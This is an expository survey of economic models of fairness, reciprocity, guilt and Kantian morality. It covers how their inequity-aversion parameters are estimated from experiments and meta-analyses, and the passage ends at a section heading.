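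Experiments conflict on whether people reward kindness more when it is intentional. Kevin McCabe, Mary Rigdon and Vernon Smith found that two thirds of second movers returned a kind move when the first mover had chosen it, and one third when the first mover had been forced to make it, which fits a mixture of concern for intentions and concern for outcomes. In a similar comparison, Gary Bolton, Jordi Brandts and Axel Ockenfels found that people rewarded forced kindness at least as much as chosen kindness. Fehr and Charness suspect that the payoff tables in that experiment were too complicated for participants to recognise a kind act. Intentions affected rewards less than punishments even in Offerman's simple game, where 75% of participants repaid deliberate help and 50% repaid accidental help, a difference that was not significant with so few participants.

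Fehr and Schmidt conclude that intentions matter more for punishment than for rewards, possibly because people notice unkindness more than kindness. Offerman's participants felt much worse when harm was deliberate than when it was accidental, but they felt about equally good whether help was deliberate or accidental.

Rabin's function is hard to use for prediction. Since k is a fraction, kindness does not grow with the stakes. If every payoff in the dilemma were ten times larger, η would have to be 40 rather than 4 to sustain cooperation. The model also allows odd equilibria. Suppose a proposer offers (8, 2) rather than (5, 5), knowing the responder will reject it. He leaves her with nothing when he could have given her 5, and she leaves him with nothing when she could have given him 8, so both have a kindness of −1. If η is 5 or more, each prefers hurting the other to taking the money. Fehr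 and Charness ask why a proposer would make an offer he knows will fail, and why he would see the rejection as hostile rather than understandable.

### Judging kindness as a game unfolds

Rabin's model covers two players who choose simultaneously. If it is applied to players who move in turn, it cannot explain the most common form of reciprocity, in which the second mover matches the first mover's choice. If the first mover expects the second mover to match him, he expects cooperating to give both players 3 and defecting to give both 1. Rabin leaves out outcomes that are worse for both players when calculating the fair payoff, so the fair payoff here is 3. Cooperating gives the second mover exactly that amount, so its kindness is zero. The first mover was only doing what was best for himself, and she has no reason to reciprocate.

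Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger (2004) extended the theory to any number of players moving in sequence. Players update their beliefs about one another's intentions after every move, and each player's choice has to be optimal at every point the game could reach, given those beliefs. When calculating the fair payoff, Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger exclude an option only if it could never benefit anyone, so they include defecting, which would benefit the first mover if the second always cooperated.

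They measure kindness in money rather than as a fraction. The fair payoff for the second mover is now 2, halfway between 3 and 1, so the first mover's cooperation has a kindness of 1. The second mover's kindness in return is 1.5 if she cooperates and −1.5 if she defects. Cooperating therefore gives her 3 + 1.5η and defecting gives her 5 − 1.5η, so she cooperates if η is at least 2/3. If the first mover defects, his kindness is −1, and defecting in return is both more profitable and more satisfying for her.

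With this change, reciprocity matters more as stakes rise, rather than less. If all payoffs are ten times larger, the η needed for cooperation falls from 2/3 to 1/15, because the product of the two kindness terms grows a hundredfold while the gain from defecting grows only tenfold. An economist who estimates η in a $10 game therefore has to choose between the two measures before applying the estimate to a $100 game.

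The theory also still allows multiple equilibria. In the ultimatum game, an offer that is certain to be rejected can be an equilibrium if each side believes the other wants to hurt it. The theory also cannot explain why onlookers punish selfish dictators, as roughly 60% did in one experiment, because the dictator has done nothing to the onlooker.

Armin Falk and Urs Fischbacher combined reciprocity with inequity aversion. In their model, a player counts an action as kind if it leaves her better off than the other player, and gives the action more weight if he could have acted differently. This explains why some people reject (8, 2) when the proposer had no choice, and why more people reject it when he had one. Charness and Rabin's extended model, in which people care less about those who misbehave, adds three parameters to their original two. It also defines preferences only in equilibrium,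 and Fehr and Schmidt consider it almost impossible to use even for the simplest games.

### Guilt about letting someone down

Beliefs can also affect utility through guilt. In a model by Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg, a player feels guilty if she gives someone less than she believes he expects. A simple linear version is

U = x − g × max(m − m′, 0),

where m is what she believes he expects, m′ is what she gives him, and g is her sensitivity to guilt. Suppose the second mover in a trust game believes that the first expects $6 back. She returns $6 if g is above 1 and nothing if it is below. If she believes he expects nothing, she returns nothing, however prone to guilt she is. Trust and distrust can therefore both be self-fulfilling.

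Promises should help players reach the better outcome, because a promise raises what the other person expects. Charness and Dufwenberg let second movers send a message before a trust game. First movers who received a promise were significantly more likely to trust, and second movers who had made one were more likely to reciprocate, whereas self-interested players would have ignored the messages.

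However, the result could mean that people dislike breaking their word, whatever anyone expects. In an experiment by Uri Gneezy, 36% of participants told a lie that would gain them $1 and cost someone else $1. When another group could make the same transfer without lying, 66% did so. Many people seem to dislike lying itself as well as the loss it causes. Guilt aversion also explains only helpful behaviour, so it cannot explain why people reject offers.

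### Whether α and β can stand in for intentions

Fehr and Schmidt reply that their model does not specify why people dislike inequality. People usually infer bad intentions from unequal outcomes, so someone who wants to punish a greedy proposer behaves as if she disliked being behind. Her α can then measure both motives together, and the model does not need to include what players believe about each other's beliefs. Fehr and Schmidt accept that Blount's results imply a different α when a random device makes the offer, but argue that α should be constant across games in which people choose freely.

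The small ultimatum games contradict the last part of this argument. Proposers chose freely between (8, 2) and an alternative, yet the share of responders with an implied α above 1/3 was 44% when the alternative was (5, 5) and 9% when it was (10, 0). An α measured in an ordinary ultimatum game, where the proposer can always offer half, is therefore a reasonable guide to other games with a fair alternative. It will overstate how often people punish someone who had no better option, and it cannot explain punishment that leaves the payoff gap unchanged.

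Fehr and Schmidt recommend a reciprocity model when intentions are a prominent part of the problem, even though such models are complex. Before using one, an economist should check whether players' options change much between the situations being compared. If they don't, a payoff-based model will often make similar predictions and be far easier to solve.

### Money that someone has earned

In a standard dictator game, neither player has a special claim to the money. Results change when people have worked for it. When John List and Todd Cherry had dictators earn their money in a quiz, about 90% gave nothing. James Konow had pairs of people prepare letters, then let one person in each pair divide their joint earnings. These dictators tended to give recipients shares closer to what the recipients had contributed, so people also respect others' claims when doing so costs them money.

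In a 1973 experiment with Austrian army recruits, Gerold Mikula found that people asked, on average, for a share of the money between an equal split and one proportional to their work. Those who had done 62.5% of the work asked for 54.5% of the money, and those who had done 37.5% asked for 42.7%.

In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (2007), Cappelen, Hole and colleagues proposed that people hold different standards of fairness. Their participants each received the same endowment and chose how much of it to invest. A random draw determined whether each dollar a person invested produced $2 or $4, so output depended on both choice and luck. Pairs then played a dictator game with their combined output.

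Suppose Ann invests $20 at the high return and produces $80, while Bob invests $10 at the low return and produces $20. The three standards divide the $100 as follows.

| Standard | Basis for a person's share | Ann | Bob | Estimated share of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | $50 | $50 | 43.5% |
| Liberal egalitarian | Amount invested | $67 | $33 | 38.1% |
| Libertarian | Amount produced | $80 | $20 | 18.4% |

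Ordinary inequity aversion gives a fourth answer. Ann invested $10 more than Bob, so they end up with equal amounts if she gets $55 and he gets $45. This split compensates her for the extra $10 she invested, but not for the higher return.

A dictator need not follow her own standard fully. If F is the amount she considers fair for herself, y is what she takes and X is the total, her utility is

U = y − φ(y − F)²/(2X),

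where φ measures how much she cares about fairness. She takes F + X/φ, up to the whole sum. With φ = 5, Ann takes $20 more than she thinks is fair. She therefore gives Bob $30 if she is a strict egalitarian, $13 if she is a liberal egalitarian and nothing if she is a libertarian. All three versions of Ann care equally about fairness, but an observer who looked only at her gifts would call the third one selfish.

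This addition makes the model only slightly less tractable, because it changes the reference point without bringing in beliefs about beliefs. But an economist has to know who contributed what, and each person now has both a fairness standard and a weight. Fehr and Charness point out that assuming exactly three standards is a strong restriction. Everyone has to fit one of them, including people who hardly care about fairness and inequity-averse people whose fair split lies between two standards. The share of people who hold each standard also varies between samples. Among Norwegian and German students in a later study, 22.5% were strict egalitarians, 42.5% liberal egalitarians and 35% libertarians.

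Differences between countries are larger still. In *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025), more than 65,000 people saw two workers, one with $6 and one with nothing, and could redistribute the money. According to Fehr and Charness, who describe earlier versions of the study, the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, was 0.26 higher when the workers' performance had determined who got the $6 than when a lottery had. Making redistribution expensive after a lottery raised the coefficient by only 0.05. Nearly 75% of people in India and China accepted the initial division whether performance or a lottery had determined it, compared with 10 to 15% in Canada, Australia and Norway. However, these participants had no money of their own at stake. In another study, people who behaved selfishly when nobody had earned the money behaved just as selfishly when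 someone had, so the fairness standard people apply as bystanders may not affect what they give.

### Fair chances or fair outcomes

A model based on final payoffs must also specify what counts when payoffs are uncertain. Suppose an inequity-averse dictator can either keep a $10 prize that she cannot split or toss a coin for it. Keeping it gives her a utility of 10 − 10β.

If fairness applies to outcomes, tossing the coin leaves her $10 ahead half the time and $10 behind the other half, for an average utility of 5 − 5α − 5β. This is always lower than her utility from keeping the prize, because α is at least as large as β, so she never tosses the coin. If fairness applies to chances, she compares expected payoffs. Each person can expect $5, so tossing the coin gives her a utility of 5, and she does it if her β is above 0.5. A dictator with α = 1 and β = 0.6 therefore keeps the prize if fairness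 applies to outcomes and tosses the coin if it applies to chances.

The lottery in the international study gives some evidence of which view people take. Either worker could have won the $6, yet many participants divided the money more equally afterwards, so they did not think a fair draw was enough reason to leave the unequal division in place. Those who left it alone may have thought the lottery fair, or may not have minded inequality.

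### Asking what would happen if everyone did the same

People may also follow a moral rule whatever other people have done or earned. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2013) modelled a person who partly judges an action by what would happen if others acted likewise, in the spirit of Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only on rules one could want everyone to follow. Their *homo moralis* has the utility function

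U = (1 − κ)π(own strategy, other's strategy) + κπ(own strategy, own strategy),

where π is her own material payoff and κ, between 0 and 1, is her degree of morality. At κ = 0 she is selfish. At κ = 1 she chooses whatever would serve her best if the other person did the same.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, if she expects the other player to cooperate, cooperating gives her 3 whatever the value of κ, while defecting gives her 5(1 − κ) + κ. She therefore cooperates if κ is at least 1/2. If she expects him to defect, the cutoff is 1/3. Morality alone therefore makes her more willing to cooperate when she expects defection, the same perverse pattern that altruism produces in this game.

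The two motives are indistinguishable in the linear public goods game, because a person contributes if κ is at least (1 − a)/[a(n − 1)], and the altruism weight θ has the same cutoff. To separate them, a researcher needs a game in which a good deed can be redundant. Suppose two neighbours see a burst pipe. Each gains 10 if at least one of them reports it, and reporting costs 2. An altruist who is sure the other will report it stays silent, because a second report helps nobody. A moral person with the same belief compares 8 from reporting with 10(1 − κ) from staying silent, since both would get nothing if both stayed silent, and reports it if κ is above 0.2.

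Alger and Weibull derived this utility function from a model of evolution. As *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) explains, they proved that κ evolves to equal the index of assortativity, which measures how far people tend to meet others of their own type. If meetings are random, κ is zero and people evolve to be selfish. The result may help explain why people behave more morally among business partners than in open markets, if partners are more likely to resemble one another.

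Morality adds only one parameter to a model, but it is harder to apply in games with different roles. A responder cannot do the same as a proposer, so a researcher has to define a strategy as a plan for both roles and have people choose before they know which role they will play.

Van Leeuwen and Alger (2024), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, studied 136 people, mostly students, who each played 18 small games: sequential prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games. They also asked participants what they expected others to do, because moral and altruistic choices both depend on those expectations. They found that two or three types of preferences described the group well. Every type had some Kantian concern, combined with a dislike of being ahead, of being behind, or of both.

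### Whether morality explains rejected offers

Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, ask whether such concerns could explain rejections in the ultimatum game. They add κ to the Fehr-Schmidt function, so that a player puts a weight of 1 − κ on her actual payoff and κ on what she would get if the other player used her strategy. If her own offer is at least as high as the lowest share she accepts, and utility is linear in money, she accepts a share s when

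s ≥ α/(1 − κ + 2α).

With α = 0, she accepts any offer, however moral she is. With α = 0.5, the lowest share she accepts is 25% if κ is 0, 29% if it is 0.25 and 33% if it is 0.5. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe conclude that a dislike of being behind, which they call spite, causes rejections and that morality amplifies it. Morality also discourages people from rejecting offers they would make themselves, since two people with that strategy would both end up with nothing.

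The amplification depends on writing the function so that κ reduces the weight on a player's own money but not the weight on being behind. If κ reduced both equally, it would not affect the lowest acceptable share. Other studies have found that people with stronger moral concerns reject more offers, which supports this form of the function, but the evidence is only correlational.

They then re-estimated the model for 96 of van Leeuwen and Alger's participants and predicted how each type would behave in ordinary dictator and ultimatum games.

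| Share of people | α | β | κ | Predicted dictator gift | Predicted lowest acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 38% | 1% |
| 33% | −0.02 | −0.08 | 0.22 | 10% | 0% |
| 38% | 0.28 | −0.30 | 0.19 | 0% | 3% |

The first type is inequity averse, the second has only moral concerns, and the third dislikes being behind and enjoys being ahead. The most and least generous types both reject some offers, which matches an earlier finding that people who give half and people who give nothing are the most likely to punish low offers.

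However, the predicted lowest acceptable offer is far too low. With separate estimates for each person, it averages about 3% of the money, compared with 33% in that earlier study. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe therefore treat the exercise as qualitative. They suggest that people behave more generously when they don't yet know their role, and that two-option games produce fewer rejections. In the original data, 81% accepted a split of 85 to 15, although rejecting it would have given both players 10.

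Van Leeuwen and Alger's conclusion about spite also holds only within a model that leaves out reciprocity. In each of their ultimatum games, the proposer could have chosen an equal split of 50 each. A responder who rejected an unequal offer may have disliked being behind or wanted to punish the proposer for passing over the equal split. The estimated α combines both motives, and separating them would require games in which the proposer had no equal split to offer.

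## Measuring preferences and sorting people into types

Estimates of α and β come from people's choices, so they depend on which choices a researcher offers. The simplest method is to find the point at which a person switches from one option to another.

### Switching points

In the ultimatum game, that point is the smallest share s that a responder accepts. In Fehr and Schmidt's model this share equals α/(1 + 2α), so

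α = s/(1 − 2s).

A responder who accepts 30% of the money but no less has an α of 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. Real offers come in steps, so a researcher usually learns only a range for α. If a responder rejects $2 out of $10 but accepts $3, her α is between 0.33 and 0.75. The ranges widen quickly for people who insist on nearly half, because a threshold of 40% implies an α of 2 and a threshold of 45% implies 4.5. If she rejects $4 but accepts $5, her α could be any number above 2.

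An ordinary dictator game reveals only whether β is above or below 0.5. To narrow it down, a researcher can let the dictator choose between keeping all $10 and an option that pays both players the same amount, y, and then vary y. Keeping everything gives her a utility of 10 − 10β, so she is indifferent when

β = 1 − y/10.

Someone who accepts $7 each, but would rather keep the $10 than accept $6 each, has a β between 0.3 and 0.4.

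Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann used ultimatum and dictator games to estimate both parameters for each participant, and found averages of 1.18 for α and 0.47 for β. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) point out in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* that these games can only produce values from 0 to 4.5 for α and from 0 to 1 for β. A responder who would gladly help someone richer has a negative α, but she accepts every offer, as a selfish responder does, so both get an α of zero. Averages from such games therefore overstate how much people dislike being behind. They also depend heavily on the few responders who reject all but nearly equal offers, since raising the smallest share one person will accept from 40% to 45% raises her α by 2.5. Responders may also reject offers out of revenge rather than a dislike of being behind, and the smallest share they accept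 doesn't show which motive they had.

### Changing the price of giving

Varying what a gift costs the dictator provides much more information. Suppose each dollar she gives becomes k dollars for the recipient. With CES preferences, she divides the money so that

xⱼ/xᵢ = [kw/(1 − w)]^(1/(1 − ρ)).

Two choices are then enough to find w, the weight on the recipient's payoff, and ρ, which sets the trade-off between equality and the total. Suppose she has $10 and gives $3.33 when the experimenter passes her gift on unchanged, so the recipient gets half as much as she keeps. When the experimenter quadruples the gift, she gives $2 and both end up with $8. Quadrupling k doubles the ratio of the recipient's payoff to hers, so 1/(1 − ρ) is 1/2 and ρ is −1. Using this ρ, we can calculate from the first choice that w is 0.2.

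Before fitting a formula, a researcher can check whether any utility function fits a person's choices. Suppose a dictator has $10 and gifts are doubled. She keeps $9, and the recipient gets $2. When she has $15 and gifts are halved, she keeps $5 and the recipient gets $5. In each case she could have given both people more than they got in the other, so no utility function that rises when both get more fits her choices.

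In the first choice, she kept $9 and gave $2 when she could have kept $5 and given $10. If she cares at all about the recipient, that alternative is better than $5 each, so she must prefer $9 and $2 to $5 each. In the second, she chose $5 each when she could have kept $9 and given $3, so she must prefer $5 each to $9 and $2. No utility function that rises with both payoffs fits both choices. Her choices violate the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). If someone's choices satisfy GARP, some utility function that rises with both payoffs fits all of them.

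Andreoni and Miller applied this test to 176 students in 2002, and nearly all of them chose consistently or came close. This shows that generosity can be as consistent as any other taste, so it makes sense to estimate a utility function for it. Passing the test is not evidence of altruism, because someone who always keeps everything also passes.

Andreoni and Miller, and later Raymond Fisman, Shachar Kariv and Daniel Markovits, fitted CES functions to individuals and found that the functions differed enormously from person to person (Fehr and Charness 2024). Fisman's group later found that, compared with students, the general population puts much more weight on other people's payoffs and cares more about equality relative to the total payoff, a difference that age did not explain.

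People still differ widely in ρ when none of the money is for themselves. Gehrke and González Amador (2026), in *Labor Market Returns to Education and Intra-family Educational Inequality*, had 246 Mexican parents divide nine tokens between two of their own children in six situations. The tokens bought places in a real course, and the researchers varied how many sessions in total the parents had to give up to make the children's outcomes equal. They classified 12.6% of parents as wanting equality whatever the total and 10.6% as caring only about the total. Among the rest, the median ρ was 0.50, and the middle half ranged from −1.12 to 0.79. These figures describe fairness between one's own children, so they don't measure w and may not apply to strangers.

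### The equality equivalence test

Varying the price of giving in a dictator game cannot reveal whether people dislike having less than others, because a dictator who does will keep enough to stay level or ahead. CES utility functions cannot represent a willingness to pay to make someone else poorer. To detect envy, a researcher also needs choices in which a person can gain money only by letting someone else get further ahead.

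Rudolf Kerschbamer's equality equivalence test, published in 2015, uses two lists of choices between an equal split and an unequal alternative. Suppose the equal split is $10 each. The alternative always gives the other person $15 in one list and $5 in the other. In both lists, the chooser's own payoff from the alternative rises from one line to the next, and the researcher notes how much she must get before she prefers it to the equal split.

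| Type | Needs this much if the other gets $15 | Needs this much if the other gets $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | $10 | $10 |
| Altruistic | Less than $10 | More than $10 |
| Inequality averse | More than $10 | More than $10 |
| Spiteful | More than $10 | Less than $10 |

This sorting requires no particular utility function. With Fehr and Schmidt's function, the switching points can also be used to calculate the weights. Someone who needs $11 when the other person gets $15 has an α of 1/4, because 11 − 4α equals 10. Someone who needs $12 when the other person gets $5 has a β of 2/7, or about 0.29.

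The payoffs in the lists also change in steps, so weak preferences can look like selfishness. If the alternatives near the middle of the first list pay her $9.50 and $10.50, anyone with an α between −0.09 and 0.11 switches in the same place as a selfish person. With finer steps, some of these people would be classified as altruistic or inequality averse without any change in their preferences.

### Fitting a model to imperfect choices

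People make mistakes and change their minds, so a few switching points can mislead. Structural estimation instead fits the parameters of a stated utility function to all of a person's choices, allowing for random error. A common assumption is that the probability of choosing option A over option B is

P(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(U_A − U_B))),

where λ measures how reliably people choose the better option. At λ = 0 they choose at random, and as λ rises they make fewer mistakes.

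Suppose a participant chooses between $10 for each person and $11 for herself with $15 for the other person. With an α of 0.5, the unequal option is worth 11 − 0.5 × (15 − 11) = 9 to her, so at λ = 1 she chooses the equal split 73% of the time, compared with 27% for a selfish participant. The researcher estimates the parameters by finding the values that make all the observed choices most likely.

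The simplest approach fits one set of parameters to everybody, as if a single "representative agent" had made all the choices. The result is an average that may not describe anyone. If half the population has a β of 0 and the other half a β of 0.6, the average is 0.3. A dictator with that β would give nothing, although half the population would split the money equally.

Estimating the parameters separately for each person avoids this problem but requires each person to make many choices. With few choices, someone who makes two careless mistakes may appear to have unusual preferences.

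A finite-mixture model is a compromise in which the researcher fixes the number of types, then estimates each type's parameters and population share together. The model also gives the probability that a particular person belongs to each type. For example, if half the population is selfish and half has an α of 0.5, a participant who chooses the equal split in the example above has a 73% chance of belonging to the second group. If she chooses it three times, the chance is 95%.

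Adrian Bruhin, Ernst Fehr and Daniel Schunk used this method in 2019. Their utility function added separate terms for returning kind and unkind acts, so that α would not reflect revenge. One set of their estimates, which Nunnari and Pozzi reproduce, has three types of people.

| Share of people | α | What giving up $1 must do to a richer person's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 40.5% | −0.159 | Raise it by at least $5.29 |
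| 47.4% | −0.065 | Raise it by at least $14.38 |
| 12.1% | 0.437 | Lower it by at least $3.29 |

The average α is −0.042, which suggests that people are on average very slightly kind to those richer than themselves, but 12% would pay to make richer people poorer. Members of the largest group are close to selfish when they have less than the other person, and a coarse list of choices could easily classify them as selfish.

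An earlier experiment by Charness and Rabin offered almost exactly the trade at which this group is indifferent. Participants could choose 400 units for themselves and 400 for another person, or give up 25 of their own so that the other person got 350 more. The other person would gain 14 units for each unit given up, and half of the participants accepted the trade.

### Measuring beliefs as well

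Choices in games also depend on what people expect others to do. Suppose a proposer in a $10 ultimatum game offers $5 rather than $3. If 90% of responders would accept $3 and she knows it, a selfish proposer would offer $3, for an expected payoff of $6.30. Offering $5 therefore implies a β above 0.36. But if she believes that only 60% would accept $3, offering it has an expected payoff of $4.20, and even a selfish proposer would offer $5. A researcher who assumes that the proposer's beliefs are accurate may therefore conclude that she is generous when she is only pessimistic about responders.

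In 2008, Charles Bellemare, Sabine Kröger and Arthur van Soest combined people's decisions with the probabilities those people gave for other players' behaviour. They studied a representative sample of the Dutch population in ultimatum and dictator games, and added squared terms to the Fehr-Schmidt function so that the penalty for unequal payoffs could grow faster or more slowly than the gap between them.

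An earlier version of Nunnari and Pozzi's *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (2022) found that the penalty for being ahead was nearly proportional to the gap, while the penalty for being behind grew more slowly as the gap widened. This gives little support to Fehr and Schmidt's adjustment to their model to explain gifts between nothing and half, which requires the penalty for being ahead to grow faster than the gap.

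The Dutch sample also showed how unrepresentative students can be. Young and educated people disliked being behind substantially less than everyone else did.

### Letting the data set the number of types

In a finite-mixture model, the researcher chooses the number of types in advance. Thomas Epper, Ernst Fehr, Julien Senn and their co-authors instead used Dirichlet process means, a clustering method that doesn't require this choice. It sums the squared distances between each person and the centre of their group, then adds a fixed penalty for every group. The best grouping is the one with the lowest total.

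Suppose four people have β values of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, and each group adds a penalty of 0.05 to the sum of squared distances from the group means. Putting everyone together gives a total of 0.31, separating everyone gives 0.20, and forming two pairs gives 0.11, so the method finds two types. If the penalty is 0.3, a single group has the lowest total. The data therefore determine the number of types only after the researcher has decided how much extra detail justifies adding a type. The advantage over a finite-mixture model is that the researcher makes this decision explicitly, without fixing the number of types in advance.

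Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023), in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, found the same three types of people in four data sets: inequality averse, altruistic and predominantly selfish. The types were also stable over time. Spiteful people were few and differed too much from one another to form a separate type, so the method placed them with the selfish or the inequality averse.

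### How many people are selfish

Fehr and Charness bring together results from the equality equivalence test and from clustering. All the participants made anonymous, one-shot choices for real money.

| Sample | Altruistic | Inequality averse | Envious or spiteful | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equality equivalence test, students** | | | | |
| Austria, 92 people | 33.7% | 11.9% | 3.2% | 48.9% |
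| Austria, 132 people | 28.0% | 8.3% | 5.3% | 58.3% |
| Austria, 195 people | 49.7% | 6.7% | 7.2% | 33.8% |
| Germany, 280 people | 29.3% | 9.3% | 1.8% | 58.3% |
| Poland, 101 people | 48.5% | 11.9% | 9.8% | 28.7% |
| **Equality equivalence test, broad samples** | | | | |
| Denmark, 885 people | 47.1% | 23.2% | 8.6% | 20.0% |
| Germany in 2016, 2,794 people | 13.4% | 64.8% | 14.0% | 5.0% |
| Germany in 2018, 2,583 people | 11.5% | 67.8% | 11.0% | 7.9% |
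| United States, 1,000 people | 27.5% | 41.9% | 8.3% | 16.6% |
| **Clustering, broad samples** | | | | |
| Denmark, 3,691 people | 30.2% | 37.3% | – | 32.5% |
| Switzerland in 2017, 816 people | 34.4% | 50.8% | – | 14.8% |
| Switzerland in 2020, 916 people | 30.5% | 45.5% | – | 24.0% |

The test leaves a few people unclassified, such as those who would pay to widen a gap in either direction.

In the equality equivalence test, every broad sample of the general population has a smaller share of selfish people and a larger share of inequality-averse people than every student sample. Economists who rely on student experiments are therefore likely to overestimate selfishness in the general population.

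The evidence that students are more often altruistic is weaker. Fehr and Charness report an average of 37% altruists among students and 19% in the broad samples. But about three quarters of the broad observations come from two waves of the same German panel, which has unusually few altruists. If each country counts once, the broad average rises to 29%. In the Danish sample, 47% were altruistic, more than in three of the five student samples.

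### Why similar samples differ

Chance cannot explain most of the variation in the table. Two of the Austrian student samples differ by 24 percentage points in their share of selfish people, more than four times the standard error of that difference. The German panel gave similar results two years apart, so the test does not produce very different shares each time it is run.

The students' field of study is part of the explanation. Engelmann and Strobel had about 380 economics and business students choose among divisions for three people that left the chooser's own payoff unchanged. Their choices reflected concern for the total payoff and for the worst-off person, but not for equality as such. When Fehr, Michael Naef and Schmidt compared different groups, most economics and business students preferred the larger total, while most students of other subjects and junior bank employees preferred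 equality. Fehr and Charness note that this comparison challenges the generality of Engelmann and Strobel's finding. The mix of fields of study in a sample could therefore considerably change its shares of altruistic and inequality-averse people.

The definition of selfishness also differs between methods. In the equality equivalence test, people count as selfish if they switch at the selfish point in both lists. The selfish cluster contains people who are "predominantly" selfish, which can include weak altruists and some spiteful people. This may be why 32.5% of Danes were selfish in the clustering study but only 20% under the test, although the two studies also used different people and choices.

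The selfish share in Switzerland was 15% in 2017 and 24% in 2020, even with the same method. That gap is also too large to be chance, and could reflect differences in recruitment or in the choices offered. The available evidence suggests that income does not affect estimates of α and β, so Fehr and Charness consider it unlikely that the differences arise because the same stakes matter less to richer people.

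Selfish people are a minority of the general population in every broad sample, but estimates of their share range from a twentieth to a third. An economist who needs this share for a model should therefore treat the whole range as plausible, or use an estimate from similar people making similar choices.

### Pooling the estimates

The December 2022 version of Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis covers 289 estimates of the Fehr-Schmidt weights from 40 articles. They give more weight to precise estimates and allow for similarity among estimates from the same study. The average α is 0.467, with a 95% probability that the true value is between 0.302 and 0.642. The average β is 0.331, with a corresponding range of 0.266 to 0.396.

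At these averages, a person would pay up to 32 cents to take a dollar away from someone richer and up to 49 cents to give a dollar to someone poorer. The average person is therefore inequality averse, but more willing to pay to help someone poorer than to harm someone richer.

The average α is less certain than its range suggests. One paper contributed 21 estimates of α, and a simpler model that does not group estimates by study gives an average of 0.300. The averages have also changed as the researchers added data, with α changing more than β. The July 2022 version, with 85 estimates, had averages of 0.426 for α and 0.290 for β. Fehr and Charness quote 0.533 and 0.326 from another version with 297 estimates.

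Almost none of the variation between estimates is sampling error. Much of it depends on whether people played a game, in which another person's actions also affected their earnings, or chose between divisions of money.

| | Individual choices | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Average α | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Average β | 0.37 | 0.23 |

Nunnari and Pozzi suggest that in games α also reflects reciprocity, and that players may see one another as opponents. The ultimatum game probably also raises estimates of α because it cannot produce negative ones.

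The meta-analysis found no significant difference between students and other people, which seems to contradict the table of types. The July version reported that students dislike being behind more than adults do, but this difference disappeared when more studies were added. Only about a quarter of the studies used non-students, and those studies also differed in their tasks and countries. The estimate is uncertain enough that α could be 0.4 higher for non-students. The equality equivalence test is better evidence on this point because it gives both groups the same kind of choice.

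Selective publication could also distort the averages. Large, imprecise negative estimates of α are missing from the literature, as are large, imprecise positive estimates of β. Nunnari and Pozzi do not consider this compelling evidence of bias, because the tasks often could not have produced such values and some of those values would imply implausible preferences. When they corrected for possible bias anyway, the average α fell to 0.340 and the average β rose to 0.404.

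### Whether α exceeds β

Fehr and Schmidt assumed that everyone minds being behind (α) at least as much as being ahead (β). In the main meta-analysis, the average α is higher than the average β, but not significantly. The difference reverses in individual choices, and also after correcting for publication bias.

The unweighted estimates fit the assumption even less well. About 40% of the α estimates (57 of 145) are zero or negative, and 36 are significantly negative. α is greater than β in only 57 of the 140 pairs of estimates. The median α is 0.12 and the median β is 0.26.

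An average α can exceed an average β even if most people have a higher β, because α can be very large and β stays below 1. If nine people have an α of 0 and the tenth has an α of 4.5, the average is 0.45. Most of the pooled estimates are averages, so they cannot be used to tell exactly how many people violate the assumption. But because the assumption fails for most estimated pairs, it is not safe to impose it on every individual.

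Dropping the assumption that α is at least as large as β changes some of the model's predictions. With four players and a return of 0.5 from the common fund, one free rider is enough to end cooperation for any α and β that Fehr and Schmidt allow. But a player with a β of 0.9 and an α of only 0.1 would keep contributing. If she held back a dollar, she would gain 50 cents, plus the equivalent of about 3 cents from narrowing the gap with the free rider. But she would also move ahead of the other two contributors, which would lower her utility by the equivalent of 60 cents.

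The pooled estimates also show no significant correlation between α and β (0.04), and neither do several studies that measured both in the same people. Fehr and Schmidt (1999) assumed a perfect correlation. If α and β kept their 1999 distributions but were independent, far fewer people would have high values of both. By Fehr and Schmidt's rule, punishment could then sustain full cooperation in about 22% of groups, rather than 61%.

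## Testing whether measured preferences predict other behaviour

An estimate of α or β is of little use if it describes only the choices used to estimate it. The easiest test of a model is whether it fits new simple choices better than other models do. It is harder to predict how a particular person will play a different game, harder still to do so a year later, and hardest to predict how that person votes or works. A model can pass the easy tests if it captures the mix of motives in a group, even if it is wrong about the individuals.

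### Comparing models on the same choices

Charness and Rabin compared models using 29 small games, in which 467 people in Barcelona and Berkeley made 1,697 decisions. About half of those offered the trade described in the previous section accepted it, taking 375 units instead of 400 so that another person got 750. Fehr and Schmidt's model rules out this choice.

In another game, the chooser got 400 either way, and 31% of choosers gave the other person 400 rather than 750. This is the strongest evidence in the data that people dislike being behind. But when 36 people could either take 200 and leave another person with 800 or leave both with nothing, none chose nothing. This is at most weak evidence that ultimatum responders, who often reject such splits, do so to punish the proposer, because only 9 to 12% chose nothing even when the other player had passed up an equal split.

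Charness and Rabin's own model, in which people care about the total payoff and the worst-off person, was consistent with 97% of the 232 choices in two-person dictator games. Inequality aversion was consistent with 75% and self-interest with 68%. A model that allows both options is consistent with whatever a person chooses, so Charness and Rabin also counted only the choices where a model allowed just one. Their model was then consistent with 87%, inequality aversion with 46% and self-interest with 64%.

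These scores come from different games, however. The 87% comes from 62 choices in two games. In one, all 36 people took 200 rather than nothing, which self-interest also predicts. In the other, 18 of 26 let the other person have the free 750. The low score for inequality aversion is more informative, because more than half of the people made choices that the model clearly ruled out.

### Three people and a fixed payoff

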